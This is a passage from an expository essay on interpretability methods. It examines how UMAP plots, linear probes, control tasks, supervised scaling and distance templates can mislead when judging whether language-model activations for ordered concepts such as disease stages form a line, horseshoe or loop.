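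A sentence's links also depend on what else is in the dataset, since each new point can displace an old neighbour. Adding a fifth disease could move the stages of the first four. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) described a related problem in an early language model, where a neuron could seem to represent one simple concept in one collection of texts and a different concept in another. They recommended testing a pattern on several datasets, which for disease stages would mean several independent sets of sentences.

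### Seeds, starting positions and distance measures

UMAP chooses at random which links to act on and which points to push away, so two runs on the same data can give different plots. Setting the random seed, a number that determines these choices, makes a run repeatable but not more accurate. Marinescu and colleagues report a packing distance of 0.1 but do not report a seed, a starting layout or repeated runs.

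The starting layout matters because the forces between distant points are too weak to correct it. By default, UMAP starts from a spectral layout, whose coordinates are the slowest-varying patterns on the network. If each stage is linked only to the next, these patterns are nearly the same two waves that PCA gives for the invented disease in the previous section, so UMAP starts with a horseshoe.

Unlike PCA, the spectral layout gives both waves about the same height, so the ends of the line falsely curve back toward each other in the initial layout. If the projection includes several diseases, the first two patterns may separate the diseases instead. A random start avoids the initial horseshoe but can leave a line folded or tangled. McInnes and colleagues recommend the spectral start for stability.

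The neighbour count $k$ can hide a real loop or create a false one. A small $k$ can break a continuous curve into pieces, and a circle cut at one point looks like an arc. A large $k$ keeps the curve together but can link its ends, as in the nine-stage example.

Another complication is that cosine distance depends on where the zero point of the space is. If all the activations share a large common component, every angle between them is small, and subtracting the mean can change which sentences are neighbours. The study doesn't mention subtracting the mean. For its cluster scores, it projected the activations into 30 dimensions instead of two to retain more information, and it may have done the same for the stage scores.

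### Elephants, flowers and a defence

The main dispute over these plots comes from single-cell genomics, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and use UMAP or t-SNE to map the cells. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) built a neural network called Picasso that fits cells to any outline the user picks, while preserving the distances between cells as accurately as possible. With it, they arranged cells in the shape of an elephant and of a flower.

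They tested Picasso on three datasets, one of embryo cells and two of brain cells. By their measures, the Picasso plots preserved distances within and between cell types about as well as the UMAP and t-SNE plots did. Presumably Picasso could have produced a ring as well.

*scBubbletree* compared distances on plots of more than 1.3 million mouse brain cells with distances in the first 20 principal components. Pairs of cells that were equally far apart on the plot were at widely varying distances in the 20 components, and the same happened in a dataset about a tenth of the size. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists non-existent trajectories among the known artefacts of these methods, and a false disease course would be a similar error.

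More data doesn't remove every distortion. *Manifold learning* (Meila and Zhang, 2023) shows a plot of 50,000 configurations of the ethanol molecule, in which two parts of the molecule can rotate. The points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which is correct because each rotation is a circle. But the algorithm also added sharp corners. Meila and Zhang say that no known practical algorithm of this kind preserves all distances along such a surface.

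In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reply that Chari and Pachter judged the plots by the wrong measures. They concede that UMAP and t-SNE don't preserve distances in the original space. But when they measured how well a plot keeps neighbours together and cell types recognisable, they found that UMAP and t-SNE plots carry biological information, unlike an arbitrary plot shaped like an elephant.

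This is a good defence of using UMAP to find groups of cells. It helps less with a circular course of disease, because a return towards health is a claim about distances, and both sides agree that the plots distort distances. UMAP handles neighbours better, but it still may not show which stage is closest to health. A good average over thousands of cells doesn't guarantee the right neighbour for one particular point, and the study's scores exclude stage 2, which would be closest to health in an orderly progression.

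### A structure that UMAP found

UMAP can reveal structure that the first few principal components miss. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker et al., 2025) used it to study a small language model with 3 million parameters. The paper describes each of 260,000 pieces of text with 16 numbers, one for each attention head. These numbers, called susceptibilities, measure how changes to a head's weights relate to the model's prediction of the next token. They aren't activations, but the plotting problem is the same.

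The plot showed a long body with a fin sticking out. The fin consisted of spaces that came after other spaces, and the number of preceding spaces tended to increase towards its outer edge. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model has some way of counting spaces, which makes the fin an example of an ordered concept. The fin wasn't visible in a plot of the first three principal components, even though these accounted for 98.4 per cent of the variance.

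UMAP made the fin visible without anyone knowing where to look, which is an advantage over the usual PCA plot, though perhaps not over PCA itself. Wang and colleagues infer that the information missing from that plot lies in the fourth component and beyond, so someone who looked at those components might have found the fin too.

They also took precautions that the disease-stage study doesn't report. They varied the neighbour count from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any feature that didn't appear in every plot. They tried a range of packing distances and repeated the analysis on three more models trained from different random starts. They then checked the original 16 numbers and confirmed that the averages change as the count of preceding spaces rises.

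The fin appeared in all four models, but it didn't form the same way in all of them. In the main model, a cluster of spaces separated from the body during training and later rejoined it, first at one end and then at the other. A second model showed a similar separation, while the other two didn't. Wang and colleagues can explain the first reattachment, since spaces that follow only a few others resemble ordinary spaces, but they call the second one more subtle. So the evidence that these tokens form their own group is better than the evidence about where the group touches the body. Whether a curve is open or closed is also a question about where parts touch.

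A loop on a UMAP plot suggests that the original activations may form a loop, but does not establish it. Plotting is a sensible way to form such hypotheses about a large dataset. But nine disease stages have only 36 pairwise distances, which fit in a small table, so there is little reason to distort them with UMAP first.

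## What does a linear probe show about order?

A linear probe uses the full activations, so it avoids the distortions of a two-dimensional plot. It searches for a direction along which the values of a concept fall in order. If that direction also orders new examples correctly, the activations carry information about the order, but the path through the values could still be straight, bent or closed. With only nine sentences, the number for each disease in the study by Marinescu and colleagues, a probe can find such a direction for any order, even a nonsensical one.

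### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose researchers have a set of activations $x_i$, each with a label $y_i$, such as the stage number. A common probe for ordered labels is ridge regression, which chooses a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot x_i - b)^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second term penalises long vectors, which tend to fit tiny accidental differences between examples, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a new activation $x$, the probe predicts $w\cdot x + b$, which depends only on how far $x$ lies along the direction $w$.

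Ridge regression assumes that the step from stage 1 to stage 2 is as large as the step from stage 8 to stage 9. A classifier avoids this assumption during training by giving each label its own probability. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, trained a classifier on four grades of medical evidence and then turned its probabilities into a single number:

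$$s(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} r_k\,p_k(h)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $p_k(h)$ is the probability of grade $k$, and $r_k$ is the rank of that grade, from 1 to 4.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the order of the predictions matches the order of the labels. It replaces the predictions and the labels with their ranks and correlates the two. A score of 1 means the order is perfect, 0 means the ranks are uncorrelated, and $-1$ means the order is exactly reversed.

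Many medical studies instead report AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random example of one class above a random example of another. Guessing gives 0.5. With four grades, researchers often compute AUROC for each grade against the other three and average the results. This average does not measure order, because renumbering the grades would not change it.

Whichever score they use, researchers should compute it on examples that they did not use to train the probe. They should choose the layer and $\lambda$ on a third set, because a model may have 80 layers, and the best of 80 test scores will overstate how well the probe performs.

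### Nine points fit any order

An activation contains thousands of numbers, but each disease has only nine sentences. Nine vectors in a space that large are almost certainly linearly independent, which means none is a weighted sum of the others. We can then find a direction that puts them in any order we like.

Since $x_i$ is not a weighted sum of the other eight vectors, some part of it is at right angles to all of them. Call this part $r_i$ and let $u_i = r_i/\|r_i\|^2$. Then $u_i\cdot x_i = 1$, and $u_i\cdot x_j = 0$ for every other stage $j$. We can pick any nine target numbers $y_1,\dots,y_9$ and add up the vectors:

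$$w = y_1u_1 + y_2u_2 + \dots + y_9u_9$$

The probe fits every stage exactly, with $w\cdot x_i = y_i$ for each stage $i$. It could fit the reverse of the medical order, or any other of the $9! = 362{,}880$ possible orders, just as well. A perfect fit on the nine sentences is therefore not evidence that the model represents the medical order.

The ridge penalty doesn't reliably prevent a probe from fitting an arbitrary order. Suppose the nine activations are all equally far apart, so that no stage is closer to its neighbours than to any other stage. The penalty then pulls every prediction towards the average by the same proportion, so the probe still ranks the stages perfectly in whichever order the researcher chose.

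The problem shrinks when there are fewer dimensions. Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Permutations of point sets in $\mathbb{R}^d$*, studied how many orders a set of points can produce when one ranks them by distance from a vantage point that can be anywhere. For the maximum, they cite a formula that Good and Tideman proved in 1977. The last two columns of the table apply it to nine points. The two columns before them give the same count for directions, which follows from

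$$Q(n+1,d) = Q(n,d) + n\,Q(n,d-1)$$

where $Q(n,d)$ is the largest number of orders that $n$ points can produce in $d$ dimensions. It equals 2 when there are two points or one dimension.

| Dimensions | Orders along a direction | Share of all orders | Orders by distance from a free point | Share of all orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 | 0.02% | 583 | 0.16% |
| 3 | 1,094 | 0.3% | 5,119 | 1.4% |
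| 4 | 9,144 | 2.5% | 27,568 | 7.6% |
| 5 | 45,992 | 13% | 94,852 | 26% |
| 6 | 143,712 | 40% | 212,976 | 59% |
| 7 | 282,240 | 78% | 322,560 | 89% |
| 8 or more | 362,880 | 100% | 362,880 | 100% |

Researchers might reduce nine activations, one for each stage, to two principal components and find a direction that puts all nine stages in order. If the order were random, such a direction would exist in at most 1 in 5,040 cases. With six components, it could exist in two out of five.

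Marinescu and colleagues' measurements of distance from the healthy sentence don't have this problem. They use a fixed reference point and aren't fitted to the stage numbers, so a steady increase in distance would have been informative.

### Leaving out one stage

With nine sentences, researchers can train a probe on eight, predict the stage of the ninth, and repeat this until each sentence has been left out once. This test is fairer, but a useless probe doesn't score zero on it.

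The nine equally distant activations give the probe no information about the missing stage, so it predicts the average of the other eight stage numbers. That average is 5.5 when stage 1 is missing and 4.5 when stage 9 is missing. The predictions fall steadily as the true stage rises, so the rank correlation between predicted and true stages is exactly $-1$.

This may help explain Singh's result for digits in a small model, where a probe predicting each digit from the other nine did worse than always guessing the average of all ten. A probe with no information would also do slightly worse, because it would guess the average of the other nine, which is always further from the missing digit than the average of all ten.

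A good score on this test also can't show that the direction means severity, because leaving out one stage only tests whether neighbouring stages have similar activations. In the invented disease from the section on horseshoes, where each stage adds one symptom, a probe with a very small penalty predicts every missing stage exactly except the two ends. It predicts stage 2 for stage 1 and stage 8 for stage 9, and the rank correlation is 0.99. But a random walk through a high-dimensional space has almost the same distances between its points, so it would score nearly as well.

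Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, used this test on weekdays, months and the number words from "one" to "ten". An ordinary classifier can't predict a label that it has never seen. They therefore built a probe in which sine waves determine the score of each label:

$$f(x) = S^{T}(W x), \qquad S_{jr} = a_j\sin(\phi_j + f_j r)$$

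The probe learns the matrix $W$ and the height $a_j$, shift $\phi_j$ and frequency $f_j$ of each wave. The waves learned from the other labels $r$ also determine the score for the missing label.

At its best, the probe identified 6 of 7 weekdays and 11 of 12 months in all six models. It did worse on number words, identifying between 5 and 8 of 10 in most models. For weekdays and months, all the errors were on the first item in the list. When the researchers reversed the list, the errors moved from Monday to Sunday and from January to December. They suspect a flaw in how the probe handles the label 0.

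Štefánik and colleagues interpret these results as extending the finding of circles to other ordered concepts. That goes further than the evidence, because the probe can use slow waves that never complete a cycle. The components of a horseshoe are also waves, and the words from "one" to "ten" have an order that doesn't loop back to the start.

### New wordings and new diseases

A better test for disease stages would describe each stage in many ways and hold some descriptions out for testing. These should differ from the training descriptions in style as well as in a few words. Štefánik and colleagues found that number probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic templates, but those trained on the templates did badly on ordinary text.

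Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, measured this kind of loss in medicine. Their probes separate correct from incorrect answers, which isn't an ordered scale, but the problem of wording is the same. They took 500 exam questions, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write every pair in textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial styles. They trained probes on the textbook versions in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They kept both answers to a question together in either the training set or the test set.

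The average AUROC was 0.775 on new textbook questions. It fell by different amounts when the questions changed:

| What changed | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Question collection: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Question collection: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

Clinical notes, with their fragments and abbreviations, were the hardest style for all four models. Training on a mix of all four styles raised the score on the other three styles by an average of 0.06. The figure for writing style depends somewhat on the rule for choosing the layer, and ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 across the three rules that Mishra and colleagues tried.

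The largest fall is the hardest to explain. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the format of the training questions made almost no difference (0.559 against 0.561). By elimination, the researchers suspect the cause is how MedMCQA's question writers wrote the wrong answers. A probe can therefore depend on a habit of the people who built a dataset, even when it still works after changes of style. For disease stages, at least some of the test descriptions should come from someone who didn't write the training descriptions.

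Testing the probe on a new disease would give stronger evidence. If a model has a general direction for severity, a probe trained on Parkinson's, COVID-19 and COPD should put the stages of Alzheimer's in order. A random walk would not pass this test, because it would take different directions for each disease. Researchers would have to leave out the healthy sentence, which all four series share, and the last one, which always begins "Someone just died from". For the remaining seven stages, random rankings would give an average rank correlation above about 0.34 across the four diseases only one time in 20.

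Dated hospital records would be harder still, because nobody wrote them to illustrate a stage.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Another check is to train the same probe on wrong labels, most simply by shuffling the labels among the training examples. When Mishra and colleagues did this, the AUROC fell to 0.488, about what guessing would give. So the probe's success depended on a real link between activations and labels.

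Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a stricter comparison. They studied ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, with probes that label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

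| Probe | Correct on real labels | Correct on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the neural network could memorise almost anything, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weaker evidence of how ELMo organises language. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. It was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

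*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control isn't much like the real task. In the real task, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same label. The ideal solution to the control is to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for new words.

This objection matters less for disease stages, because every description of a stage should have the same label in the real task too. A suitable control would put the nine stages in a random order and use that order for all their descriptions. This would be much more useful than shuffling labels from sentence to sentence, because a probe can identify a stage even if the stages have no natural order. If the descriptions of each stage form a tight group, a probe could learn the random order and apply it correctly to new wordings, so testing on held-out wordings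 doesn't by itself solve the problem of having only nine points.

If neighbouring stages have similar activations, a linear probe should read the medical order more easily than a random one. In the invented disease, the medical order needs a vector $w$ with a squared length of 8, since each of the eight symptoms adds one stage. A random order needs a squared length of 120 on average, because the predicted position has to jump up and down from one stage to the next. The vector for a random order is therefore nearly four times as long and magnifies any noise from the wording nearly four times as much, so the probe's predictions on new sentences should be worse. If the stages are all equally far apart, every order needs a vector of the same length. Any single random order may partly match the medical order by chance, so researchers should average over many.

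*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two such controls for probes that predict whether activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover an answer elsewhere. The first assigns the same random label to all activations at a given position in the reasoning, to test whether the probe has merely learned position. The second shuffles the real labels within each position. The probes' AUROC was higher than the second control's by 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

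### Grades of medical evidence

In one large test of an ordered medical scale, Tayebi Arasteh collected 20,611 short medical claims with four grades of supporting evidence, from high to very low. He recorded the activation at the last token of each claim in 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, including medical and reasoning models. He then tested the probes on 3,093 claims kept out of training.

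The median AUROC was 0.718, with a range from 0.695 to 0.757, so every model's activations contained some information about the grade. The median accuracy was 47 per cent, compared with the study's baseline of 25 per cent for guessing among four grades. However, always answering "low" would be right 48.5 per cent of the time, because 1,501 of the test claims have that grade. Only three of the 22 models have a higher published accuracy.

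The grades don't fall neatly along one direction either. The median rank correlation between predicted and true grades was 0.372, far below the maximum of about 0.93, which is less than 1 because so many claims share a grade. The grades must therefore overlap heavily, although the paper describes the result as a projection along one direction that orders the claims "monotonically". The predicted grade is also a weighted average of four probabilities, which draw on several directions.

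Much of the information also comes from the vocabulary. A classifier that used only the words and short character strings in each claim, without any language model, reached an AUROC of 0.789. After controlling for this classifier's predictions, the activations had a rank correlation of only 0.114 with the grade. When Tayebi Arasteh trained probes on two of the three grading systems and tested them on the third, the AUROC was 0.520, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

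Nearly all the "very low" claims came from one database of clinical trials, while the "high" ones came mainly from a list of overturned medical practices and a set of public-health recommendations. A probe can therefore do fairly well by recognising each source's writing style.

The probes may also have overfitted, in which case the activations hold more information than these scores suggest. A well-fitted classifier should at least match the accuracy of always answering "low", unless its training favours the rarer grades. Combining the activations with the word-based classifier also lowered the AUROC by 0.056, although adding useless information should do little harm. The smallest model had the highest score, possibly because larger models generally have longer activation vectors, which give a probe more room to overfit.

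A probe's selectivity, its margin over probes trained on shuffled labels, can be high even when the probe mostly detects vocabulary. The probes for evidence grades scored 0.27 above the shuffled-label probes but relied mostly on vocabulary. Shuffling breaks the link between the label and everything else, including the wording, so the comparison can't distinguish a probe that detects the grade from one that detects the wording. This result is a counterexample to a claim in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, which takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

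### Grades of eye disease

*Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* avoids the vocabulary problem because its models grade photographs. Its DR dataset contains 35,126 photographs of the retina, each assigned one of five grades of diabetic retinopathy, from no disease to the most advanced form. A detailed prompt raised the rank correlation on this dataset to about 0.76.

A probe could get that score just by telling healthy eyes from diseased ones, so the score isn't strong evidence of an ordered scale of severity. About 73 per cent of the photographs show no disease. If a probe separated these perfectly from the rest and ranked the four grades of disease at random, its rank correlation would be 0.755. If it also put the four grades in perfect order, the score would rise only to 0.774, because so many photographs are tied. We therefore can't judge from the published scores, 0.756 to 0.758,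 how well the models order the grades of disease.

Accuracy gives a better indication. A probe that detected disease perfectly but labelled every diseased case "moderate", the most common grade of disease, would be right 88.5 per cent of the time. In three of the four models for which the study reports accuracy, a linear probe was right between 90.5 and 91.1 per cent of the time, so it must have had some information about severity as well. In the fourth, LLaVA-NeXT, it was right 84 per cent of the time.

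With the detailed prompt, the rank correlation was already about 0.75 at layer 2 in all three models tested and hardly changed in later layers. The paper suggests that this prompt improves the result by helping the model gather information from the image, but two layers leave little room for that. The researchers also chose the DR probes by their score on the test photographs, which should have inflated the result only slightly because there were about 7,000 photographs.

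A dataset of old colour photographs gives cleaner evidence that a prompt can make an order easier for a linear probe to read. It has 265 photographs from each decade from the 1930s to the 1970s, so no decade can dominate the score. The prompt raised the rank correlation for the decade from 0.551–0.586 to 0.773–0.843. For the ages of people in photographs, the correlation reached 0.938. These results don't show whether the models use this information in their answers.

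### What the probe leaves out

Even a perfect probe is compatible with late stages coming back towards the first. Let $s_k$ be the position of stage $k$ along the probe's direction, and let $q_k$ be everything else in its activation. The two parts are at right angles, so

$$\|x_k - x_1\|^2 = (s_k - s_1)^2 + \|q_k - q_1\|^2$$

The probe measures only differences along the severity direction, while the distance between two activations also includes their differences in every other dimension. Suppose the healthy sentence is stage 1 and each stage moves one unit along the severity direction, so stage 3 is 2 units from the healthy sentence and stage 7 is 6 units from it. In all the other dimensions together, stage 3 is 10 units away, and stage 7 is 7 units away because its wording is similar to the healthy sentence. The full distances are then about 10.2 and 9.2, so stage 7 is closer to the healthy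 sentence even though the probe puts the stages in perfect order.

A linear probe can also do fairly well when the stages form a closed circle. For nine stages evenly spaced around a flat circle, with death right next to health, the best linear probe has an $R^2$ of 0.64 and a rank correlation of 0.77. It broadly separates early stages from late ones but mixes up the order within each half. A rank correlation that high would therefore be no evidence against a loop.

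A perfect probe score wouldn't rule out a loop if the circle also bends into other dimensions, as the circle of months does in word embeddings. With twelve months in general position, some direction orders them from January to December, even though December and January are neighbours in the full space.

Curved paths and accurate probes can occur together. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* reports that the age groups in the photographs of people form an "ordinal arc" in the first three principal components. The arc appears in the middle and late layers, where the linear probes also predict age best.

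## How can a line, a horseshoe and a loop be told apart?

A line, a horseshoe and a loop differ in the distances between centroids in the full space, especially the distance from the last value to the first. This difference can be small if the data are noisy or if similarity fades quickly between values further apart in the order. A linear probe can succeed on all three shapes, and a two-dimensional plot can make an open path look almost closed, so neither is a reliable way to tell them apart.

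### The gap between the ends

Nine stages have 36 pairwise distances, but two ratios summarise most of what is needed to tell the shapes apart. *Context Is King* (David and Fomin, 2026) uses the closure ratio, which is the distance between the last value and the first divided by a typical distance between neighbours. It is about 1 on a loop and larger on an open path. The return ratio is also useful. It is the distance from the first value to the last divided by the distance from the first value to the value farthest from it. It equals 1 when the last value is the farthest, and it falls as the end of the path comes back towards the start.

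The table gives both ratios for nine stages in arrangements from earlier sections, plus one in which the stages have no order at all.

| Arrangement of nine stages | Closure ratio | Return ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 8.0 | 1.00 |
| Each stage adds one symptom | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Similarity halves with each step | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| Flat 270-degree arc | 2.4 | 0.71 |
| Closed circle | 1.0 | 0.35 |
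| All stages equally far apart | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Nine unrelated points that are all equally far apart also have a closure ratio near 1, so that ratio alone cannot establish a loop. Only the circle is low on both ratios. Neither ratio would detect a return by some other stage, such as Llama's stage 7 for Parkinson's, so researchers should also publish the 36 distances between stages.

Noise from wording makes open paths look closed. Suppose each centroid is the average of $n$ sentences, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance that wording adds, summed over all dimensions. The measured squared distance between two stages is then, on average,

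$$\|x_i - x_j\|^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}$$

The extra term is the same for every pair, so it matters most for the shortest distances, those between neighbouring stages. In the disease where each stage adds one symptom, if two wordings of one stage lie twice as far apart as two neighbouring stages, the closure ratio falls from 2.8 to about 1.5 with one sentence per stage, but only to 2.7 with forty.

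Researchers can also remove the extra term by splitting the wordings into two halves, $A$ and $B$, computing each stage's centroid in each half, and using $(x_i^A - x_j^A)\cdot(x_i^B - x_j^B)$ as the squared distance. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average. This doesn't remove a quirk that every wording of a stage shares, such as a verb that no other stage uses.

### Fitting a shape on purpose

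Distances in the full space mix the stage with everything else an activation holds. Tiblias and colleagues designed supervised multidimensional scaling to look for a subspace in which the values take a particular shape. Researchers choose the shape in advance and write down how far apart each pair of labels would be on it. The method then looks for a linear map $W$ that reproduces those distances, by minimising

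$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i<j}\left(\|W(x_i - x_j)\|^2 - d(y_i,y_j)^2\right)^2$$

where $x_i$ is an activation, $y_i$ is its label and $d$ is the distance on the chosen shape. With labels scaled from 0 to 1 and $\delta = |y_i - y_j|$, three of the candidate shapes are

$$d_{\text{line}} = \delta, \qquad d_{\text{half circle}} = 2\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\delta\right), \qquad d_{\text{circle}} = 2\sin\big(\pi\min(\delta,\,1-\delta)\big)$$

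The half circle and the circle belong to one family, $2\sin(\theta\delta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle the arc covers (180 degrees for the half circle and 360 for the circle). The candidates also include versions of the line and half circle on a logarithmic scale, and a cluster shape in which all different labels are equally far apart. They don't include an arc of 270 degrees, so such an arc would have to be classified as a half circle or a circle. Estimating $\theta$ would be an easy improvement.

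Minimising $\mathcal{L}$ directly is slow, so Tiblias and colleagues take a shortcut. They work out coordinates for the ideal shape and then use ridge regression to predict those coordinates from the activations. The method is therefore a linear probe whose target is a position on a shape instead of a single number. They score it on activations that the regression hasn't seen. If the map puts two of these activations a distance $p$ apart, and the ideal shape would put them a distance $q$ apart, the score is

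$$S = \frac{\sum (p - q)^2}{\sum q^2}$$

where both sums run over all pairs. This score, the stress, is 0 for a perfect fit.

Each prompt contains a description of three people and a question about them. In the dates task, each person did something on a given day, such as taking a bus on the 16th of January, and the model has to name who did it first. In the historical events task, the prompts refer to a year indirectly, for example through the day Pius X became Pope. The next table gives the stress at the end of the prompt for Llama 3.2 3B, converted from the published logarithms. The last column shows the best shape's stress after the researchers shuffled the labels.

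| What the model must track | Line | Half circle | Circle | Logarithmic line | Best shape, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in a year | 0.157 | 0.117 | **0.104** | 0.294 | 0.370 |
| Historical events, 1900–2000 | 0.164 | **0.137** | 0.181 | 0.175 | 0.486 |
| Durations, 1 day to 4 years | 0.155 | 0.122 | 0.155 | **0.053** | 0.599 |
| Times of day | 0.487 | 0.382 | **0.298** | 0.549 | 0.373 |

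A circle fits dates best, which makes sense because dates wrap around. Events of the twentieth century are best fit by a half circle, as the theory of horseshoes would predict for a sequence with two ends. The same shapes fit dates and events best in the other three instruction-tuned models in the analysis. For durations, a logarithmic line fits best by a wide margin, but the durations in the prompts were spaced roughly logarithmically, and Tiblias and colleagues say that the compression may come from their dataset.

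The choice between an open and a closed shape is much less secure. For dates, replacing the line with a half circle reduces stress by three quarters as much as replacing it with a full circle. For times of day, the circle's stress is 0.298, not far below the 0.373 it gets with meaningless labels. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the two values are even closer, at about 0.35 and 0.38. The time-of-day sentences contain two times, whose representations may interfere at the end of the prompt. The researchers do find a clear circle at the time expression itself.

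The shapes' scores were close, so significance tests were used to separate them. In five rounds of tenfold cross-validation, the best shape usually did about as well as the next three. When each shape was scored on 500 bootstrap samples, which are random resamples of the same data, the best shape was reliably ahead on every task but one.

More resamples make an average more precise but don't add any new sentences. For dates, the published standard errors imply that scores from single resamples vary by about 0.13 for the half circle and 0.09 for the circle on the logarithmic scale, while the gap between the two shapes is 0.12. The two scores probably rise and fall together across resamples, so the circle may still fit better in most of them. This is decent evidence that dates fit a circle slightly better, but it doesn't show whether the same would be true with new prompts.

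### When every shape fits

Supervised scaling chooses a new subspace for each shape, a weakness that matters a great deal for disease stages. When Tiblias and colleagues asked Llama which person had acted in a given season, the activations formed four groups, and the line, half circle, circle and cluster shapes all had a stress below 0.002. Nearly any shape fits four groups because a linear map into three dimensions can move them to any four positions.

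A linear probe can fit nine points in any order, and nine tight groups of wordings, one for each stage, have the same problem. One linear map can put the groups on a line and another can put them on a circle, and both will appear to hold up on held-out wordings. The shuffled-label control doesn't catch this, because shuffling labels from sentence to sentence gives different labels to wordings in the same group.

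A more demanding test is to leave out whole stages at the end of the order. Suppose researchers fit the circle to stages 1 to 6, then check where the map puts stages 7, 8 and 9. If the activations lie on a flat circle, the map puts these stages in the right places, on the way back to stage 1. If each stage adds a new symptom, the map was fitted without data on the last three symptoms, so it puts all three stages at the same point as stage 6.

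The scaling of the labels can also impose a loop, because the circle formula gives a distance of zero between labels 0 and 1. This suits dates, since the 31st of December is next to the 1st of January. But if a researcher scaled nine disease stages from 0 to 1, the formula would put health and death at the same point. The labels should be 0, 1/9, 2/9 and so on up to 8/9, which leaves one ordinary step between the ends. The task about warm and cold months has only two labels, and a similar problem probably explains its odd result, in which the circle's logarithmic score is exactly zero in every model.

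### Comparing the distances with a template

Instead of searching for a subspace, David and Fomin compare the whole set of distances with the set that a shape would produce. They subtract the mean of all the centroids, measure the cosine distance between each pair, and compute the Spearman correlation between these distances and a template. For a ring of $N$ values, the template is the number of steps between two values by the shorter way round:

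$$T_{ij} = \min(|i-j|,\ N-|i-j|)$$

Comparing the data with templates requires no fitting, so there is no flexible map that could distort the data to match a shape. But the ring and line templates are similar, because values that are close on one are usually close on the other. The correlation between the two templates is 0.62 for seven values and 0.65 for nine. A perfectly straight order therefore scores fairly high as a ring.

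A horseshoe matches the ring even better. If seven values follow a path on which every step takes a new direction, as in a random walk, this procedure gives a correlation of 0.69 with the ring and 0.87 with the line. The important score is the ring correlation minus the line correlation, which David and Fomin also report. With nine stages and plain Euclidean distances, this difference is $-0.35$ for any open order in which distance grows steadily with separation, $+0.35$ for a regular ring, and about zero for the flat 270-degree arc.

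David and Fomin used these tools to test whether a prompt can change a concept's shape. They told models that the calendar had been redefined and that the only valid order of the weekdays was a scrambled one. They then recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, averaged over many questions. In Gemma 31B, the largest Google model they used, the activations had a correlation of 0.87 with a ring in the new order and $-0.03$ with a ring in the usual order. In Alibaba's Qwen 27B, the correlations were 0.67 and $-0.01$. In the smaller Qwen 9B, the activations still correlated more with the usual order (0.44) than with the new one (0.10).

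Gemma's score is higher than a straight line or a random walk would produce, but Qwen 27B's is not. The closure ratios are more direct evidence of whether the order closes into a loop.

| What the prompt says about the scrambled weekdays | Closure ratio, Gemma 31B | Closure ratio, Qwen 27B |
|---|---|---|
| A numbered list | 2.09 | 1.96 |
| A list that also names the last and first days together | 2.19 | 1.84 |
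| A list that says, by position, that the last leads to the first | 1.47 | 1.85 |
| A list that says, by name, that the last day leads to the first | 1.09 | 1.36 |

A sentence in the prompt about wrapping around can join the two ends into a loop, at least in Gemma, but mentioning the two end values together can't. The effect doesn't depend on days already having a cycle, because the same sentence lowered the ratio in Gemma from 2.7 to 1.06 for nouns with no order of their own, such as "apple", "river" and "chair". A loop in a model's activations may therefore come from the prompt's instructions rather than from anything the model learned about the concept. The disease-stage sentences don't include any statement that something repeats, but adding a question or an instruction in a follow-up experiment could change the shape being measured.

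The same study used an instruction to impose a straight order on the weekdays, and its results show that a horseshoe can easily be mistaken for a half-open ring. In Qwen, the imposed line still had a correlation of 0.65 with the ring template. Its effective dimension, a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over the principal components, was 2.7. David and Fomin expect about 1 for a line and at least 2 for a ring, and they conclude that the instruction only partly opened the ring. But a seven-step random walk would have a correlation of 0.69 and an effective dimension of 2.3, so Qwen may have followed the instruction fully and represented the open order as a curve.

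### Persistent homology

Persistent homology looks for loops without using the order of the values. It starts with unconnected points and raises a distance threshold. It links two points once the threshold reaches the distance between them, and fills in a triangle when three points are all linked to each other. A loop appears when the links surround a hole and disappears when triangles cover the hole. A loop that lasts over a wide range of thresholds is more likely to be part of the data's shape than one that disappears almost immediately.

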